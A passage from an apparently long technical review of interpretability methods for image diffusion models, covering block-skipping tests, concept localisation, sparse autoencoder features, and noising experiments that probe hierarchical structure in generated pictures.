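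Avrahami and colleagues also examined attention in one edit, which put an avocado in a man's hand. In the vital layers, positions where the avocado belonged attended strongly to the word "avocado", while positions meant to stay unchanged attended to the picture. In the other blocks, both kinds of position attended mostly to the picture. This is only one example, but it suggests why the edit could take effect.

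The method did poorly at turning a photograph into an oil painting, moving a cat to the other side of the frame, and replacing a background completely. These failures suggest that the vital layers together carry style and layout as well as objects. The results don't show which of the ten layers carry style, which carry layout, and which carry objects.

For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, the supplement lists only blocks 0, 7, 8 and 9 of 24 as vital. *Seg4Diff* also singled out block 9, where it found text value vectors with large norms and the best object maps. In FLUX.1-dev, it singled out two blocks, and one of them, block 17, is also vital. The agreement is more convincing because the studies measured quite different things.

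Fan, Wang and colleagues (2026) later used the skipping test in *DiFuse* to shortlist blocks to read activations from in UniWorld-V1, a model that both answers questions about pictures and generates them. They fed activations from block 18 of its generator into the part that answers questions. After the same training, the average score on spatial questions was 73.7 with those activations and 71.9 without them. The generator was instructed to produce a depth map, though, which may account for some of the spatial information.

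### Replacing the text with a neutral prompt

A network that receives an ordinary but less specific prompt stays much closer to its training than one that receives zeros. Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025), in *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, used such prompts to locate artists' styles, celebrities, copyrighted characters, landmarks, animals and unsafe content. Their method has three steps:

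1. Generate pictures from prompts such as "the Batman walking through a desert", and measure how much the tokens for "the Batman" contribute to the image in each block.
2. Rank the blocks by this contribution and select the top $K$.
3. Generate the pictures again, but give the selected blocks the text for "a character walking through a desert".

For text token $j$ and image position $i$, the contribution is

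$$\left\| \sum_h a^h_{ij}\, v^h_j\, W^h_o \right\|$$

where $a^h_{ij}$ is the attention weight in head $h$, $v^h_j$ is the token's value, and $W^h_o$ is the matrix that turns the head's output into part of the block's update. Unlike a plain attention map, this measure takes the length of the value into account.

The important blocks formed a narrow group in SANA, a small, fast diffusion transformer, but were more spread out in PixArt-alpha. The results also depended on the subject. In PixArt-alpha, which has 28 blocks, using neutral text in the top four was enough to remove the styles of about 80% of the artists. Removing Picasso's style usually took six to eight blocks, and removing Van Gogh's took about 12.

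In FLUX, replacing the text in the selected blocks removed celebrities, landmarks and copyrighted characters more easily than animals. Zarei and colleagues take this to mean that knowledge of animals is spread over more blocks. Another explanation is that people recognise Einstein only when his face is nearly perfect, but can recognise a panther from a rough likeness. Weakening the text signal would then make Einstein unrecognisable before the panther, even if the model used the same blocks for both.

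The PixArt-alpha results are easier to interpret than the FLUX ones. PixArt-alpha uses cross-attention to a fixed text encoding, so when the prompt is swapped in one block, the other blocks still receive the original prompt. In FLUX, the neutral text passes through the text stream to later blocks and can affect ones that the experimenters did not select.

Attention contribution is a useful but imperfect guide to the right blocks. Zarei and colleagues compared the six blocks it ranked highest in PixArt-alpha with the best of 28 windows of six adjacent blocks. Their choice lowered a measure of style similarity by 0.070, compared with 0.081 for the best window. The window had the advantage of being chosen by its results, while their method needed no search and was about 28 times faster.

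They then fine-tuned only the selected blocks. Training five of PixArt-alpha's 28 blocks removed an artist's style about as well as training all of them, and did less damage to other styles. The localisation is therefore useful, but this doesn't prove that the style was stored in those blocks, because a block can learn to suppress a style that another block produces.

### Where a stereotype attaches to a person

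In *FAIRFLOW*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) traced how gender and race become attached to the person in a picture. They used pairs of prompts that named the same occupation but a different gender or race. They ran both prompts from the same starting noise and copied the image tokens' activations at one block from the second run into the first, only during the noisiest 30% of the noise levels. They did not copy the text tokens' activations. They then measured how close the result came to the second picture.

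The effect was concentrated in a few blocks, which they call "semantic binding hubs".

| Study and test | FLUX.1-dev | Stable Diffusion 3 Medium |
|---|---|---|
| Avrahami and colleagues, skipping a block | 0, 1, 2, 17, 18, 25, 28, 53, 54, 56 | 0, 7, 8, 9 |
| Chen and colleagues, copying image activations | 2, 18, 26, 54 | 0, 1, 3, 19, 21, 22 |

In FLUX.1-dev, three of the four hubs are also vital layers. If the four hubs were chosen at random, an overlap that large would occur only about 1.5% of the time. In Stable Diffusion 3, the lists share only block 0, which is what chance would produce. So the two tests probably pick out some of the same blocks in FLUX.1-dev, but that doesn't extend to Stable Diffusion 3.

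The score measures resemblance to the whole second picture, which may also differ from the first in pose, clothing or background. A high score therefore doesn't show that a block acts on gender or race in particular.

Chen and colleagues also propose a role for each hub. They say that in FLUX.1-dev, block 2 sets up coarse structure, block 18 brings in the attribute, and block 54 spreads it across the picture. They infer these roles from attention patterns, such as how strongly image positions draw on the word for the attribute. Changing one hub's attention and checking for the predicted failure would be a stronger test. Attention patterns also don't explain block 26, which had a large effect when they copied its activations but showed little attention activity. They suppose that the feed-forward layers of later blocks do the relevant work.

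Another experiment gave Stable Diffusion 3 prompts that named an occupation but no gender or race. During generation, the text tokens soon came to resemble those of a prompt specifying the stereotypical gender or race more than those of the opposite prompt. Chen and colleagues suggest a loop in which a stereotyped person starts to appear in the image, the text tokens change to reflect this, and they then push the image further toward the stereotype. Joint attention makes this possible, but the text encoder could also have placed the occupation closer to the stereotype from the start. Preventing the text tokens from attending to the image would show how much the loop contributes.

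### When one block can cover for another

Tests that disturb a single block can miss backups, just as the window test can in a U-Net. Two blocks that each add enough "red" to make an apple red would both look unimportant. If $D_i$ is the damage from skipping block $i$ and $D_{ij}$ is the damage from skipping both, then

$$D_{ij} > D_i + D_j$$

is a sign that the blocks can cover for each other. FLUX.1-dev has 1,596 pairs of blocks, so testing every pair would take 28 times as many pictures as testing every block.

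Artists' styles in PixArt-alpha suggest that testing one block at a time can miss blocks that matter. If Van Gogh's style survives until his name is withheld from about 12 blocks, such a test might find that no block matters for it.

Some blocks can be removed together with little measured effect. To speed up FLUX.1-dev, Li and colleagues removed blocks 30, 40 and 50 and skipped some of the guidance calculations. Adding both changes to TeaCache, a method that reuses results between steps, lowered a score trained on human preferences only from 28.90 to 28.86. The three blocks evidently do not compensate for one another in ways that affect this score much, although other blocks may still be compensating for all three.

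Severe damage can also mislead. Skipping block 0 produces noise, but every other block depends on its output, so the noise doesn't show that block 0 composes the picture. Skipping block 56, the last block, damages texture. This may be because the block specialises in texture, or because no later block can correct a small error within that step.

The damage to an image from skipping a block is a poor measure of what that block contains. This is clearest in the middle blocks, where probes tend to detect objects best, yet skipping any one block usually does little damage.

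### How this differs from a U-Net

In SDXL, InstantStyle and B-LoRA found separate blocks for layout or content and for style. *TexTailor* found no such clear division in the three MMDiTs it studied. Colour, shape and spatial relations had similar profiles across the blocks in every test, and amplifying the text in the same blocks improved all three. This is evidence against separate blocks for colour and position.

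The scoring weakens the evidence, though. Li and colleagues told the vision-language model to answer "no" about an object's colour if the object was missing, and about a spatial relation if the objects were unclear. A disturbance that ruins the objects therefore lowers both scores, even if the block has nothing to do with colour or position. Scoring only the pictures in which the objects are still recognisable would make it easier to distinguish a block's effects on colour and position from its effects on the objects themselves.

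The comparison with SDXL is also indirect because *TexTailor*'s main tests did not include style. The closest equivalent would be to give some blocks of PixArt-alpha one prompt and the rest another, as Voynov and colleagues did with Stable Diffusion, and see which blocks control the object, its position and its style. PixArt-alpha suits this well because its text stays fixed from block to block. In FLUX or Qwen-Image, the experimenter would have to stop each prompt from affecting the next block through the text stream, and the prompt could still affect it through the image.

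## Sparse autoencoders and the features they find by block and by step

A sparse autoencoder learns a large dictionary of vectors, called features, from a model's activations, so researchers don't have to choose which concepts to test beforehand, as they do with probes and prompt swaps. It rewrites each activation as a sum of a few features. Researchers then try to work out what a feature represents by looking at which pictures, and which parts of them, make it active.

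The method comes from research on language models, where a single neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is that a network has more concepts to represent than it has neurons, so each concept corresponds to its own direction in the activations, and these directions overlap a little. The overlap causes few problems as long as only a few concepts are present at once. A sparse autoencoder is meant to recover these directions.

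### Encoder, decoder and loss

Surkov, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *One-Step is Enough*, trained sparse autoencoders on SDXL Turbo, which generates a picture in one to four steps. They used the update that a transformer block adds to the image activations. If $h$ is this update at one position of the image grid, the encoder computes

$$s = \operatorname{ReLU}\big(\operatorname{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b) + b_{\text{act}})\big)$$

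and the decoder rebuilds the update as

$$\hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,s + b$$

The encoder gives every feature a score. TopK keeps the $k$ highest scores and sets the rest to zero, and ReLU sets any remaining negative scores to zero. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the feature vectors $f_1, f_2, \dots$, so the decoder multiplies each vector by its coefficient in $s$ and adds the results to $b$. With four features, $k = 2$ and scores of 3.0, 0.2, 1.5 and −0.4, the coefficients are 3.0, 0, 1.5 and 0, and the rebuilt update is $3.0f_1 + 1.5f_3 + b$.

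Training minimises

$$L = \|h - \hat h\|^2 + \tfrac{1}{32}\,\|h - \hat h_{\text{aux}}\|^2$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second deals with dead features, which have not activated in the last 10 million training examples. It uses $\hat h_{\text{aux}}$, a reconstruction made only from dead features, so that training keeps updating them and they may become useful again. Neither term depends on whether people can interpret the features.

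Other versions choose the active features differently. *Residualized Temporal Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Diffusion Models* (2026) uses BatchTopK, which keeps the largest coefficients across a whole batch, so some positions can use more features than others.

In Surkov and colleagues' first working version, a block's update was a 16 by 16 grid with 1,280 numbers at each position, or 327,680 numbers in all. The dictionary had 5,120 features, four times as many as there were numbers at each position. At each position, the encoder computed 5,120 scores and kept 10, so the whole grid had at most 2,560 nonzero coefficients. All 256 positions shared the same encoder and decoder, so a given feature, such as 4,977, stood for the same vector at every position.

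### From a feature to a heatmap and an edit

A feature has one coefficient at each of the 256 positions. Arranged on the 16 by 16 grid and enlarged to the size of the picture, these coefficients show where the feature is active. In a 512 by 512 picture, each coefficient covers 32 by 32 pixels.

To edit a region, one adds the feature's vector to the block's update there:

$$h'_{ij} = h_{ij} + A_{ij}\,f_\rho$$

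Here $A_{ij}$ is the strength of the edit at position $(i,j)$. Suppose a cat's face covers 4 by 4 positions and $f_\rho$ is a feature for tiger texture. Setting $A$ to a positive value at those 16 positions and to zero at the other 240 should give the cat a tiger's stripes. A negative value reduces the feature. Surkov and colleagues add the vector to the original update without passing the update through the autoencoder, so the reconstruction error doesn't affect the picture.

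Classifier-free guidance complicates this because the network runs twice at each step. Adding the tiger feature to both runs of ordinary SDXL produced no visible stripes, even at double strength. Adding it to the prompted run worked, and also subtracting it from the unprompted run worked best. The guidance formula suggests why. If the feature changes a run's noise prediction by $\delta$, then with a guidance scale of 7.5 the final prediction changes as follows:

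| Where the feature goes | Change in the guided prediction |
|---|---|
| Added to both runs | $\delta$ |
| Added to the prompted run only | $7.5\,\delta$ |
| Added to the prompted run, subtracted from the other | $14\,\delta$ |

This assumes the feature has the same effect on both runs, which is only roughly true. It still shows that the same edit can look useless or powerful depending on the run.

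### Moving features between pictures

Surkov and colleagues trained autoencoders for four of SDXL Turbo's 11 transformer blocks. To choose the four, they removed each block's update in turn on five prompts and looked for the largest changes. The chosen blocks were down.2.1, the last in the shrinking half; mid.0, at the bottleneck; and up.0.0 and up.0.1, the first two in the enlarging half. They generated pictures in a single step from 1.5 million prompts, which gave 384 million training vectors per block.

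Pictures that strongly activate the same feature tend to resemble one another. Their average CLIP similarity was between 0.70 and 0.76, depending on the block. It was 0.65 to 0.67 for pictures grouped by individual neurons, 0.57 for random pictures and 0.89 for pictures from the same prompt.

The team built a test called RIEBench to find out whether the features also control the picture. It works as follows:

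1. Run two prompts that differ in one respect, such as "a cute little bunny with big eyes" and the same phrase with "pig", from the same starting noise.
2. Use a segmentation model to mark the animal in each picture.
3. Find the features that take up a larger share of the activity inside the pig's outline than inside the bunny's.
4. Run the bunny prompt again, adding the features most typical of the pig and, for most kinds of edit, subtracting those most typical of the bunny.

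The score for feature $\rho$ in the third step is

$$\gamma_\rho = \frac{s_\rho^{\text{pig}}}{\sum_{\rho'} s_{\rho'}^{\text{pig}}} - \frac{s_\rho^{\text{bunny}}}{\sum_{\rho'} s_{\rho'}^{\text{bunny}}}$$

where each $s$ is an average over the positions inside the outline. The test covers nine kinds of edit, such as changing an object, a pose or a style. After discarding pairs in which the pictures or outlines were wrong, the team had 296 left. They used their best autoencoders, with 160 active features at each position instead of 10.

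One comparison method changed individual neurons, of which each block has 51,200, and another, called steering, changed the whole update inside the outline. For every kind of edit except deleting an object, the sparse features gave a better CLIP match to the new prompt for the same amount of change to the picture. Deleted objects often reappeared somewhere else.

Steering was also very effective. Moving more features at normal strength gave results increasingly close to those of steering, as expected, because all the features together add up to roughly the whole update. The practical advantage of the features is that one can move only some of them.

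### A composition block, a detail block and a style block

Surkov and colleagues concluded that down.2.1 handles composition, up.0.0 local detail and up.0.1 colour, texture and style. Users of SDXL already knew down.2.1 and up.0.1 as the "composition" and "style" blocks. The table shows which edits in RIEBench drew most of their features from each block. It also shows the average colour change, on a scale up to 765, when the team strongly reduced a feature wherever it was active. (The paper's caption swaps "inside" and "outside", which contradicts its text.)

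| Block | Edits that used it most | Change where the feature was active | Change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| down.2.1 | None | 148 | 116 |
| mid.0 | None | 69 | 32 |
| up.0.0 | Object, content, pose | 105 | 38 |
| up.0.1 | Colour, material, background, style | 125 | 27 |

The evidence for up.0.1 is the strongest. The team ran the model on an empty prompt with all of a block's features switched off except one. For up.0.1, the resulting images matched the word "texture" slightly better than photographs of real textures did, with a CLIP score of 0.20 against 0.18 for the photographs. Regions that activated the same feature were also more alike in colour for up.0.1 than for any other block. The earlier window test by Basu, Rezaei and colleagues also points to up.0.1, because their best window for style in SDXL starts at that block's first layer.

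The role of down.2.1 in composition is less certain. RIEBench rarely selected features from this block, which surprised the team because the same features had strong effects when they tried them by hand. The benchmark may be unsuited to finding composition features. Its paired pictures start from the same noise and nearly the same prompt, so they often share a layout, and the score picks out only what differs. The score also compares how active the features are, and a feature can have a large effect without being very active.

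The colour measurements give better support. Reducing a down.2.1 feature changed the rest of the picture almost as much as it changed the area where the feature was active, as one would expect if the block affects the whole arrangement. But this doesn't show that the change was specifically in layout.

### From one step to many

Beyond the one-step setting, the autoencoders still explained much of the variance in SDXL Turbo's four-step runs and in 20-step runs of ordinary SDXL, and their features could still be used to edit pictures in both. The active features stayed much the same from one step to the next, but this result is weaker than it sounds because the latent itself changes little between neighbouring steps. Comparing the first and last steps would show more.

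When Surkov and colleagues limited an edit to a few of SDXL's 25 steps, up.0.1 features began to work later in the run than down.2.1 features. A block's role may therefore be more visible at some steps than at others.

They also trained an autoencoder on block 18 of FLUX.1-schnell, and its features could change pictures from FLUX.1-dev as well. They chose that block because it had unusually large activations and mattered in every exploratory test. Block 18 also stood out in experiments that skipped blocks in FLUX.1-dev. However, the FLUX evidence consists only of example pictures, and the edits added the feature to every block from 18 onward, so they don't show what block 18 does by itself.

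### Predicting the layout at the first step

*Emergence and Evolution of Interpretable Concepts in Diffusion Models* trains separate autoencoders for the first, middle and last denoising steps in 50-step runs of Stable Diffusion 1.4. It does this for three blocks: the bottleneck and the nearest transformer block on each side. Each dictionary has 5,120 features.

They labelled the features using object masks rather than descriptions from a language model. After generating pictures from 40,000 prompts, they used existing vision models to name and outline the objects in them. A feature received an object's name if the area where it was active and the area inside the object's outline had an intersection over union (IoU) above 0.5. A feature could receive several names, such as "field", "lawn" and "golf course".

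To predict where a church will appear, the method takes the most active features at each position and compares their labels with the word "church". It makes this comparison with a model that gives related words similar vectors. The positions that match closely enough form the predicted outline. On 5,000 new prompts, the bottleneck's features at the first step gave outlines with an average intersection over union (IoU) of about 0.26, although the predicted clean image still showed nothing recognisable.

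The paper doesn't give a baseline for the IoU of 0.26. Its appendix includes a random baseline of 0.25, but for a different test, which measures whether an object ends up in the right quarter of the picture. Marking the whole picture as "church" would give an IoU equal to the share of the picture that the church covers. In Tang and colleagues' attention-map study, marking the whole picture scored about 0.20 on Stable Diffusion 2.0. That study used different objects and prompts, but 0.26 may not be much better than this simple method.

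Some of the score could also come from patterns common to many pictures, such as grass usually being at the bottom. Comparing each prediction with the outline of the same kind of object in a different picture would show how much these patterns contribute.

The outlines were more accurate at the middle step and improved little after that. At the last step, one church's outline left out the doors and windows, probably because more specific features were active there. This hints at whole-to-part structure, but it is only one example. Separate autoencoders with separate labels could also produce this result even if the model represented the church in the same way throughout.

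### Moving objects and changing style

The intervention results are more convincing. The team tried to confine each of ten objects, including a dog and a phone, to one quarter of the picture by adding the object's features at the bottleneck in that quarter and subtracting them elsewhere. They then used a segmentation model to locate the object's centre. For style, they added a feature for cartoons, beaches or paintings at every position and tested it on 1,000 prompts. They counted a style edit as a success if it raised the picture's CLIP match with the feature's labels by any amount.

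| Part of the run edited | Object in the chosen quarter | Successful style edits | Average rise in CLIP match | Change to the picture (LPIPS) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First 40% | 80% | 69% | 0.007 | 0.653 |
| Next 40% | 35% | 93% | 0.021 | 0.385 |
| Last 20% | 23% | 78% | 0.006 | 0.114 |

An object would land in the right quarter 25% of the time by chance, so the early edits clearly controlled position. In the middle of the run, the same kind of edit mostly distorted the picture. One edit meant to move a large book left it in place and turned a teacup into a book. Style edits worked best in the middle. Late edits changed only minor textures, yet 78% of them counted as successes, so the success measure is lenient.

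The edits were not equally strong, though. For moving objects, the strength setting was 4,000 early, 400 in the middle and 1,000 late. Some of the early advantage may come from the stronger edit, although the distortions in the middle suggest that a stronger edit there would have done more damage. Testing every stage over the same range of strengths would show whether strength explains the difference.

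The early failure with style is also hard to interpret. For the early and late stages, the team picked the features whose labels best matched the labels of the chosen middle-stage features. The labels are names of objects, so a poor match could explain why an early "painting" feature did not produce a painting. In Sammani and colleagues' prompt-switching experiments, by contrast, words for sketches and paintings had to arrive early. The two studies used different models and different kinds of intervention, and adding a vector at every position may force a late change that a new word in the prompt cannot.

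### Specialised blocks or layout everywhere

Surkov and colleagues found that different blocks have different roles. In the Stable Diffusion 1.4 study, the layout could be read from all three blocks studied, and none showed strong specialisation for it. The outlines were best in the enlarging half of the network and worst at the bottleneck, where the grid is only 8 by 8.

These findings are compatible. A block that adds fur needs the dog's position, so a researcher can read that position there even if another block determined it. Surkov and colleagues' features in up.0.0 show the same thing, since they mark collars and lower jaws very precisely.

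The findings on the bottleneck are harder to reconcile. Editing it had only subtle effects in SDXL Turbo (mid.0) but reliably moved objects in Stable Diffusion 1.4. The team studying Stable Diffusion 1.4 needed a very large edit and suspected that skip connections were weakening it. The models also differ in size, grid and number of steps. That team edited only the bottleneck, so the obvious next test would be to make the same edits in all three blocks of Stable Diffusion 1.4 and compare their effects.

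In *SharedSAE*, Lei and Yao (2026) trained one dictionary of 10,240 features for the same four blocks of SDXL as Surkov and colleagues, across all 50 steps. Small adjustments to the encoder allow for differences between blocks and noise levels. Because the dictionary is shared, one can follow a single feature through the whole run.

For most concepts, down.2.1 contributed the largest share of the activity, but its share generally fell during the run while the shares of mid.0 and up.0.1 rose. Features for "train" and "horse" in down.2.1 were active early and then faded, and other features in up.0.1 took over. This suggests that the blocks have different roles but their relative contributions change as the picture develops.

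One term in the autoencoder's training loss pushes each block's average coefficients to resemble those at the bottleneck, so some of the overlap between blocks may come from the autoencoder rather than the image model. But that term alone would not produce a steady shift from one block to another over the denoising steps.

### Features in diffusion transformers

Huang, Zhuo and colleagues (2026), in *TIDE*, trained an autoencoder for each of the 28 blocks of PixArt-alpha. Activations vary in scale as noise decreases, so they first adjust each one according to the noise level $t$:

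$$x_{\text{mod}} = x\,(1 + \text{scale}(t)) + \text{shift}(t)$$

A small network supplies the scale and shift. On new pictures, this reduced the average squared error from 0.0123 to 0.0102.

The autoencoders reproduced the activations closely, with a cosine similarity of about 0.96, but they were much less sparse than the others. The default version had 73,728 features and a stated sparsity of 5%. If that means 5% of the features are active, each position uses nearly 3,700 of them, compared with 10 or 160 in SDXL Turbo. Having so many active features makes accurate reconstruction much easier but also makes it much harder to explain a position by its features.

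Huang and colleagues say that the features reveal a hierarchy, with "3D" features such as near, far and shadow, class features such as house and bird, and finer ones such as beak. To find these features, they gathered 1,000 pictures for each target, chosen to have few distractions, and looked for matching activity in the second-deepest block. The results show that features for houses, windows and beaks exist together in one block, but not that the model represents a window as part of a house, which would require links between the features. They also claim to confirm that generation runs from coarse to fine, but the main paper reports no measurements of this.

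Another of their tests replaced a block's activations with the reconstruction and measured picture quality by FID, where lower is better. The score rose from 7.30 to 10.49 for block 4, 8.92 for block 10 and only 7.34 for block 28, the last block. Huang and colleagues conclude that deeper blocks contain richer meaning. A simpler explanation is that an error in block 4 passes through 24 more blocks, each of which can make it worse.

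### What reconstruction error leaves out

With 10 active features, Surkov and colleagues' autoencoders explained between 59% and 74% of the variance in the four blocks' updates. The autoencoder for down.2.1 had the best reconstruction, but replacing the original update with that reconstruction changed the picture the most, with an LPIPS of 0.26 compared with about 0.15 for the other blocks. The information the autoencoder missed in down.2.1 evidently mattered more, which fits the block's wide influence. The percentage of variance explained is therefore a poor guide to how much of the picture is missing.

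In the Stable Diffusion 1.4 study, autoencoders with 10 active features explained 52 to 58% of the variance at the first step but only 37 to 51% at the last. Half or more of the block's update at late steps may therefore lie outside the features. If an experiment with these features changes only texture at late steps, that result covers only the part of the update that the features capture.

A high explained-variance score can also be misleading. In *D-Scope*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 150 autoencoders on two diffusion transformers that generate a picture in one step. One autoencoder explained 99.97% of the variance while using only 1.5% of its features. A few very large activations could cause this. For example, if one entry in each activation vector has a variance of 10,000 and all the others together have a variance of 3, an autoencoder that reproduces only the large entry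 explains 99.97% of the variance, though the information about dogs and grass may be in the other entries.

### Would another training run find the same features?

An autoencoder starts with random weights, so a second training run on the same activations might produce different features. Surkov and colleagues cite preliminary evidence from language models that separate runs find largely the same features, but they did not repeat their own training. One could test this by training two autoencoders from different random weights, matching each feature in one to the feature with the closest vector in the other, and checking whether their heatmaps agree.

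In the Stable Diffusion 1.4 study, the cartoon feature is number 1,722 in three separately trained autoencoders, one each for the first, middle and last steps. Each autoencoder has 5,120 features in an arbitrary order, so the match is unlikely to be a coincidence. The three probably started from the same random weights. If so, the match is weak evidence that the feature would also appear with different starting weights.

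Lei and Yao tested a different kind of stability. They kept the autoencoder fixed and checked whether a concept's top ten features stayed the same when the prompt or the starting noise changed. About nine of the ten stayed the same with different prompts, but only about seven did with different starting noise. A list of "horse features" based on a single noise seed is therefore partly due to chance, even without retraining the autoencoder.

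The way an autoencoder is trained also affects what it finds. When Xu and colleagues changed only the autoencoder's type or how they centred the activations, keeping the same generator and block, the number of usable features changed greatly. A dictionary may therefore lack a feature for "beak" because of how it was trained, rather than because of anything in the generator.

### Who names the features

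Researchers name most features by looking at the pictures that activate them most strongly. Those pictures can suggest a neater meaning than the feature has, because weaker activations may follow a different pattern. Surkov and colleagues had GPT-4o, a vision-language model, name the features of down.2.1 from a small set of pictures, and it produced names such as "Yarn and Knitting Textiles". They found its names unsatisfactory for the other three blocks.

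They then tested the names on prompts that closely matched them. The features were active in at least one part of the image in 60% of the resulting pictures, compared with 6% for random prompts. So the names are informative, but either they are often incomplete or the features miss many of the cases the names cover.

Labels based on masks are more objective, but they only work for things with outlines. The Stable Diffusion 1.4 team chose their style features partly by looking at the pictures that activated each feature most strongly. They also found features that were always active in a particular corner or along an edge, whatever the picture showed. They suspect this happens because the top-k rule keeps a fixed number of features active even where fewer would do.

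Even a good name only describes what activates a feature, and adding the feature's vector may have a different effect. Xu and colleagues tested this with 1,000 edits such as "red dress" and "wooden table". For each edit, they automatically chose one feature by comparing the requested words with the picture patches that most activated each feature. Adding that feature moved the target region closer to the request, on average, with every autoencoder and generator they tried. The best autoencoders achieved 78 to 86% of the improvement from a dense direction computed using a picture of the desired result.

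The same score was used to choose the strength of each edit and to judge the result, so the absolute gains are probably too high. The edits also changed other parts of the picture. For example, a feature that is active only on dresses can still alter the wall behind them. Selecting features that matched the request better did not consistently reduce these changes.

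## Testing for hierarchy by partly noising an image and regenerating it

Sparse autoencoders can find features for "house" and "window" without showing that the model treats a window as part of a house. The forward-backward experiment tests for such structure without examining the network's internals. The experimenter adds random noise to a finished picture up to a chosen level, uses the network to fully denoise it, and compares the result with the original. The network generates new content to replace whatever the noise destroyed. Repeating the test with fresh noise gives many variants of one picture, and raising the noise level shows what is lost first.

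### Changing the class of a photograph

Sclocchi, Favero and Wyart (2024), in *A Phase Transition in Diffusion Models Reveals the Hierarchical Nature of Data*, ran this experiment on ImageNet photographs. They used a U-Net that generates 256 by 256 pixel pictures without a prompt or class label, and a noising process of 1,000 steps. A little noise changed only details, such as a leopard's eyes. After about 500 steps of noise, the regenerated picture usually showed a different kind of object but sometimes kept pieces of the original. A jaguar had the paws and ears of the dog it replaced, and a sofa's armrests had the shape of a car's headlights.

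To measure this, the team ran the original and regenerated pictures through ConvNeXt, an image classifier whose shallow layers respond to simple local patterns and whose last layer gives the class. They used 10,000 pictures, ten from each ImageNet class, and computed the cosine similarity between the two sets of activations at every layer. In the shallow layers, similarity fell smoothly as noise increased. In the last layer, it stayed higher at first, then dropped sharply at around 500 steps. Beyond that point, similarity was highest in the shallow layers. Three ResNet classifiers showed the same pattern.

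The drop may look sharper than it is, because the team plotted the most common similarity at each noise level instead of the average. Even if the share of pictures that change class grows gradually, the most common value jumps when that share passes about half.

The crossing is the more important result, because class can also be lost suddenly in data that has no hierarchy. Sclocchi and colleagues showed this with artificial data that formed two clusters in 1,024 dimensions. Class similarity dropped there too, at about 60% of the noising steps, but similarity at the classifier's other layers followed the same course, and the curves never crossed.

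However, unlike photographs, those clusters have no spatial structure. Noise hides fine detail first, so mostly broad areas of light and colour survive at high noise, and ConvNeXt's shallow layers may register these. A butterfly that inherited a leopard's colours and black spots fits this explanation and the idea of reusable parts equally well. The dog's paws fit it less well, but they are a selected example. A test could pair each photograph with an unrelated one that looks the same when blurred, and measure how similar the shallow layers' activations are.

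### A random grammar for pictures

To test whether a hierarchy would produce the crossing, Sclocchi and colleagues used the random hierarchy model, an artificial dataset whose true structure is known. A class generates a few parts, each part generates smaller parts, and so on down to the visible symbols. Each level has $v$ possible symbols, and each symbol has $m$ alternative rules for replacing it with $s$ symbols on the level below. The rules are random, except that no two symbols can produce the same group of $s$ symbols, so the parent can always be identified from a complete group.

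Only a small share of all possible strings follows the rules. *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) uses a version with four levels, six symbols, four rules per symbol and two symbols per rule, which allows about 6.4 billion strings out of 2.8 trillion. The model is simpler than real pictures because all allowed strings are equally likely and its parts have fixed positions and never overlap.

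### Two levels by hand

Take a grammar with two levels of rules, three symbols at each level and two rules for each symbol:

| Class | Produces | Part | Produces |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | PQ or QR | P | 11 or 23 |
| B | PR or RQ | Q | 12 or 31 |
| C | QP or RP | R | 22 or 33 |

Suppose class A produces PQ, P produces 11 and Q produces 12, giving the string 1112. Hiding the second digit, which stands in for adding noise, leaves 1?12. The last pair, 12, must come from Q. The first pair begins with 1, so it could be 11, from P, or 12, from Q. But no class produces QQ, so we can infer from the neighbouring Q that the first pair came from P and the missing digit is 1.

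Now hide the whole first pair, leaving ??12. Belief propagation, an exact method of inference on trees, works up from the digits to the class and then back down. On the way up, P, Q and R are equally likely for the first part, with probability 1/3 each, and the second part is certainly Q. For each class, one multiplies the probabilities of the two parts in each rule and adds the results:

- Class A: $\tfrac13 \times 1$ for PQ, plus $\tfrac13 \times 0$ for QR, which makes $\tfrac13$.
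- Class B: $\tfrac13 \times 0$ for PR, plus $\tfrac13 \times 1$ for RQ, which makes $\tfrac13$.
- Class C: $\tfrac13 \times 0$ for QP, plus $\tfrac13 \times 0$ for RP, which makes 0.

Dividing by the total gives classes A and B a probability of 1/2 each. Going back down the hierarchy, class A requires P as the first part, so the hidden digits are 11 or 23. Class B requires R, so they are 22 or 33. The regenerated string is therefore 1112, 2312, 2212 or 3312, each with probability 1/4. The last two belong to a new class but still contain the original 12, much as the jaguar kept the dog's paws.

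### Why the class disappears suddenly

For larger trees, Sclocchi and colleagues averaged the upward calculation over the random choice of rules. They assumed that noise leaves each visible symbol with a belief of $1-\epsilon$ in its true value and spreads the remaining $\epsilon$ evenly over all $v$ symbols. The probability of the correct symbol at the bottom is then $p = 1 - \epsilon + \epsilon/v$. One level up, it becomes approximately

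$$F(p) = \frac{g + r f\,(1-g)}{g + f\,(1-g)}, \qquad g = p^s, \quad r = \frac{m-1}{mv-1}, \quad f = \frac{mv-1}{v^s-1}$$

Here $g$ is the probability that the whole group is right, $f$ is the share of all other possible groups that the grammar allows, and $r$ is the share of those allowed groups that have the right parent. The second term in the numerator accounts for wrong groups that still have the right parent. The denominator includes all groups the grammar allows.

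The team's main example had $v=32$, $m=8$ and $s=2$, so $f$ is about 0.25. Applying the formula repeatedly from two starting points gives:

| Levels above the visible symbols | Starting at 0.40 | Starting at 0.20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.52 | 0.13 |
| 4 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| 6 | 0.88 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.03 |

The probability rises towards 1 above a threshold of about 0.29 ($\epsilon \approx 0.73$) and falls to 1/32, equivalent to a random guess, below it. In a deep tree, a small increase in noise near this threshold therefore makes the class unrecoverable. The visible symbols change more gradually because each has its own direct but noisy evidence. Exact inference on ten-level trees closely matched these predictions and also produced the crossing.

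A threshold exists only if the grammar is restrictive enough, roughly when $sf < 1$. Such a grammar allows few wrong groups, so neighbouring symbols can reveal an error. Otherwise, even slight noise makes the class of a very deep tree unrecoverable. The small grammar of P, Q and R allows six of the nine possible pairs, which is too many for a threshold however many levels it has.

The team also trained a seven-layer classifier on strings from a seven-level grammar. When they regenerated noisy strings by exact inference, the similarity curves for its layers crossed as ConvNeXt's had. The result supports using classifier layers as a stand-in for levels of a hierarchy. It also shows that a hierarchy can produce the crossing, although in photographs the survival of broad colours could also explain it.

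### Patches that change together

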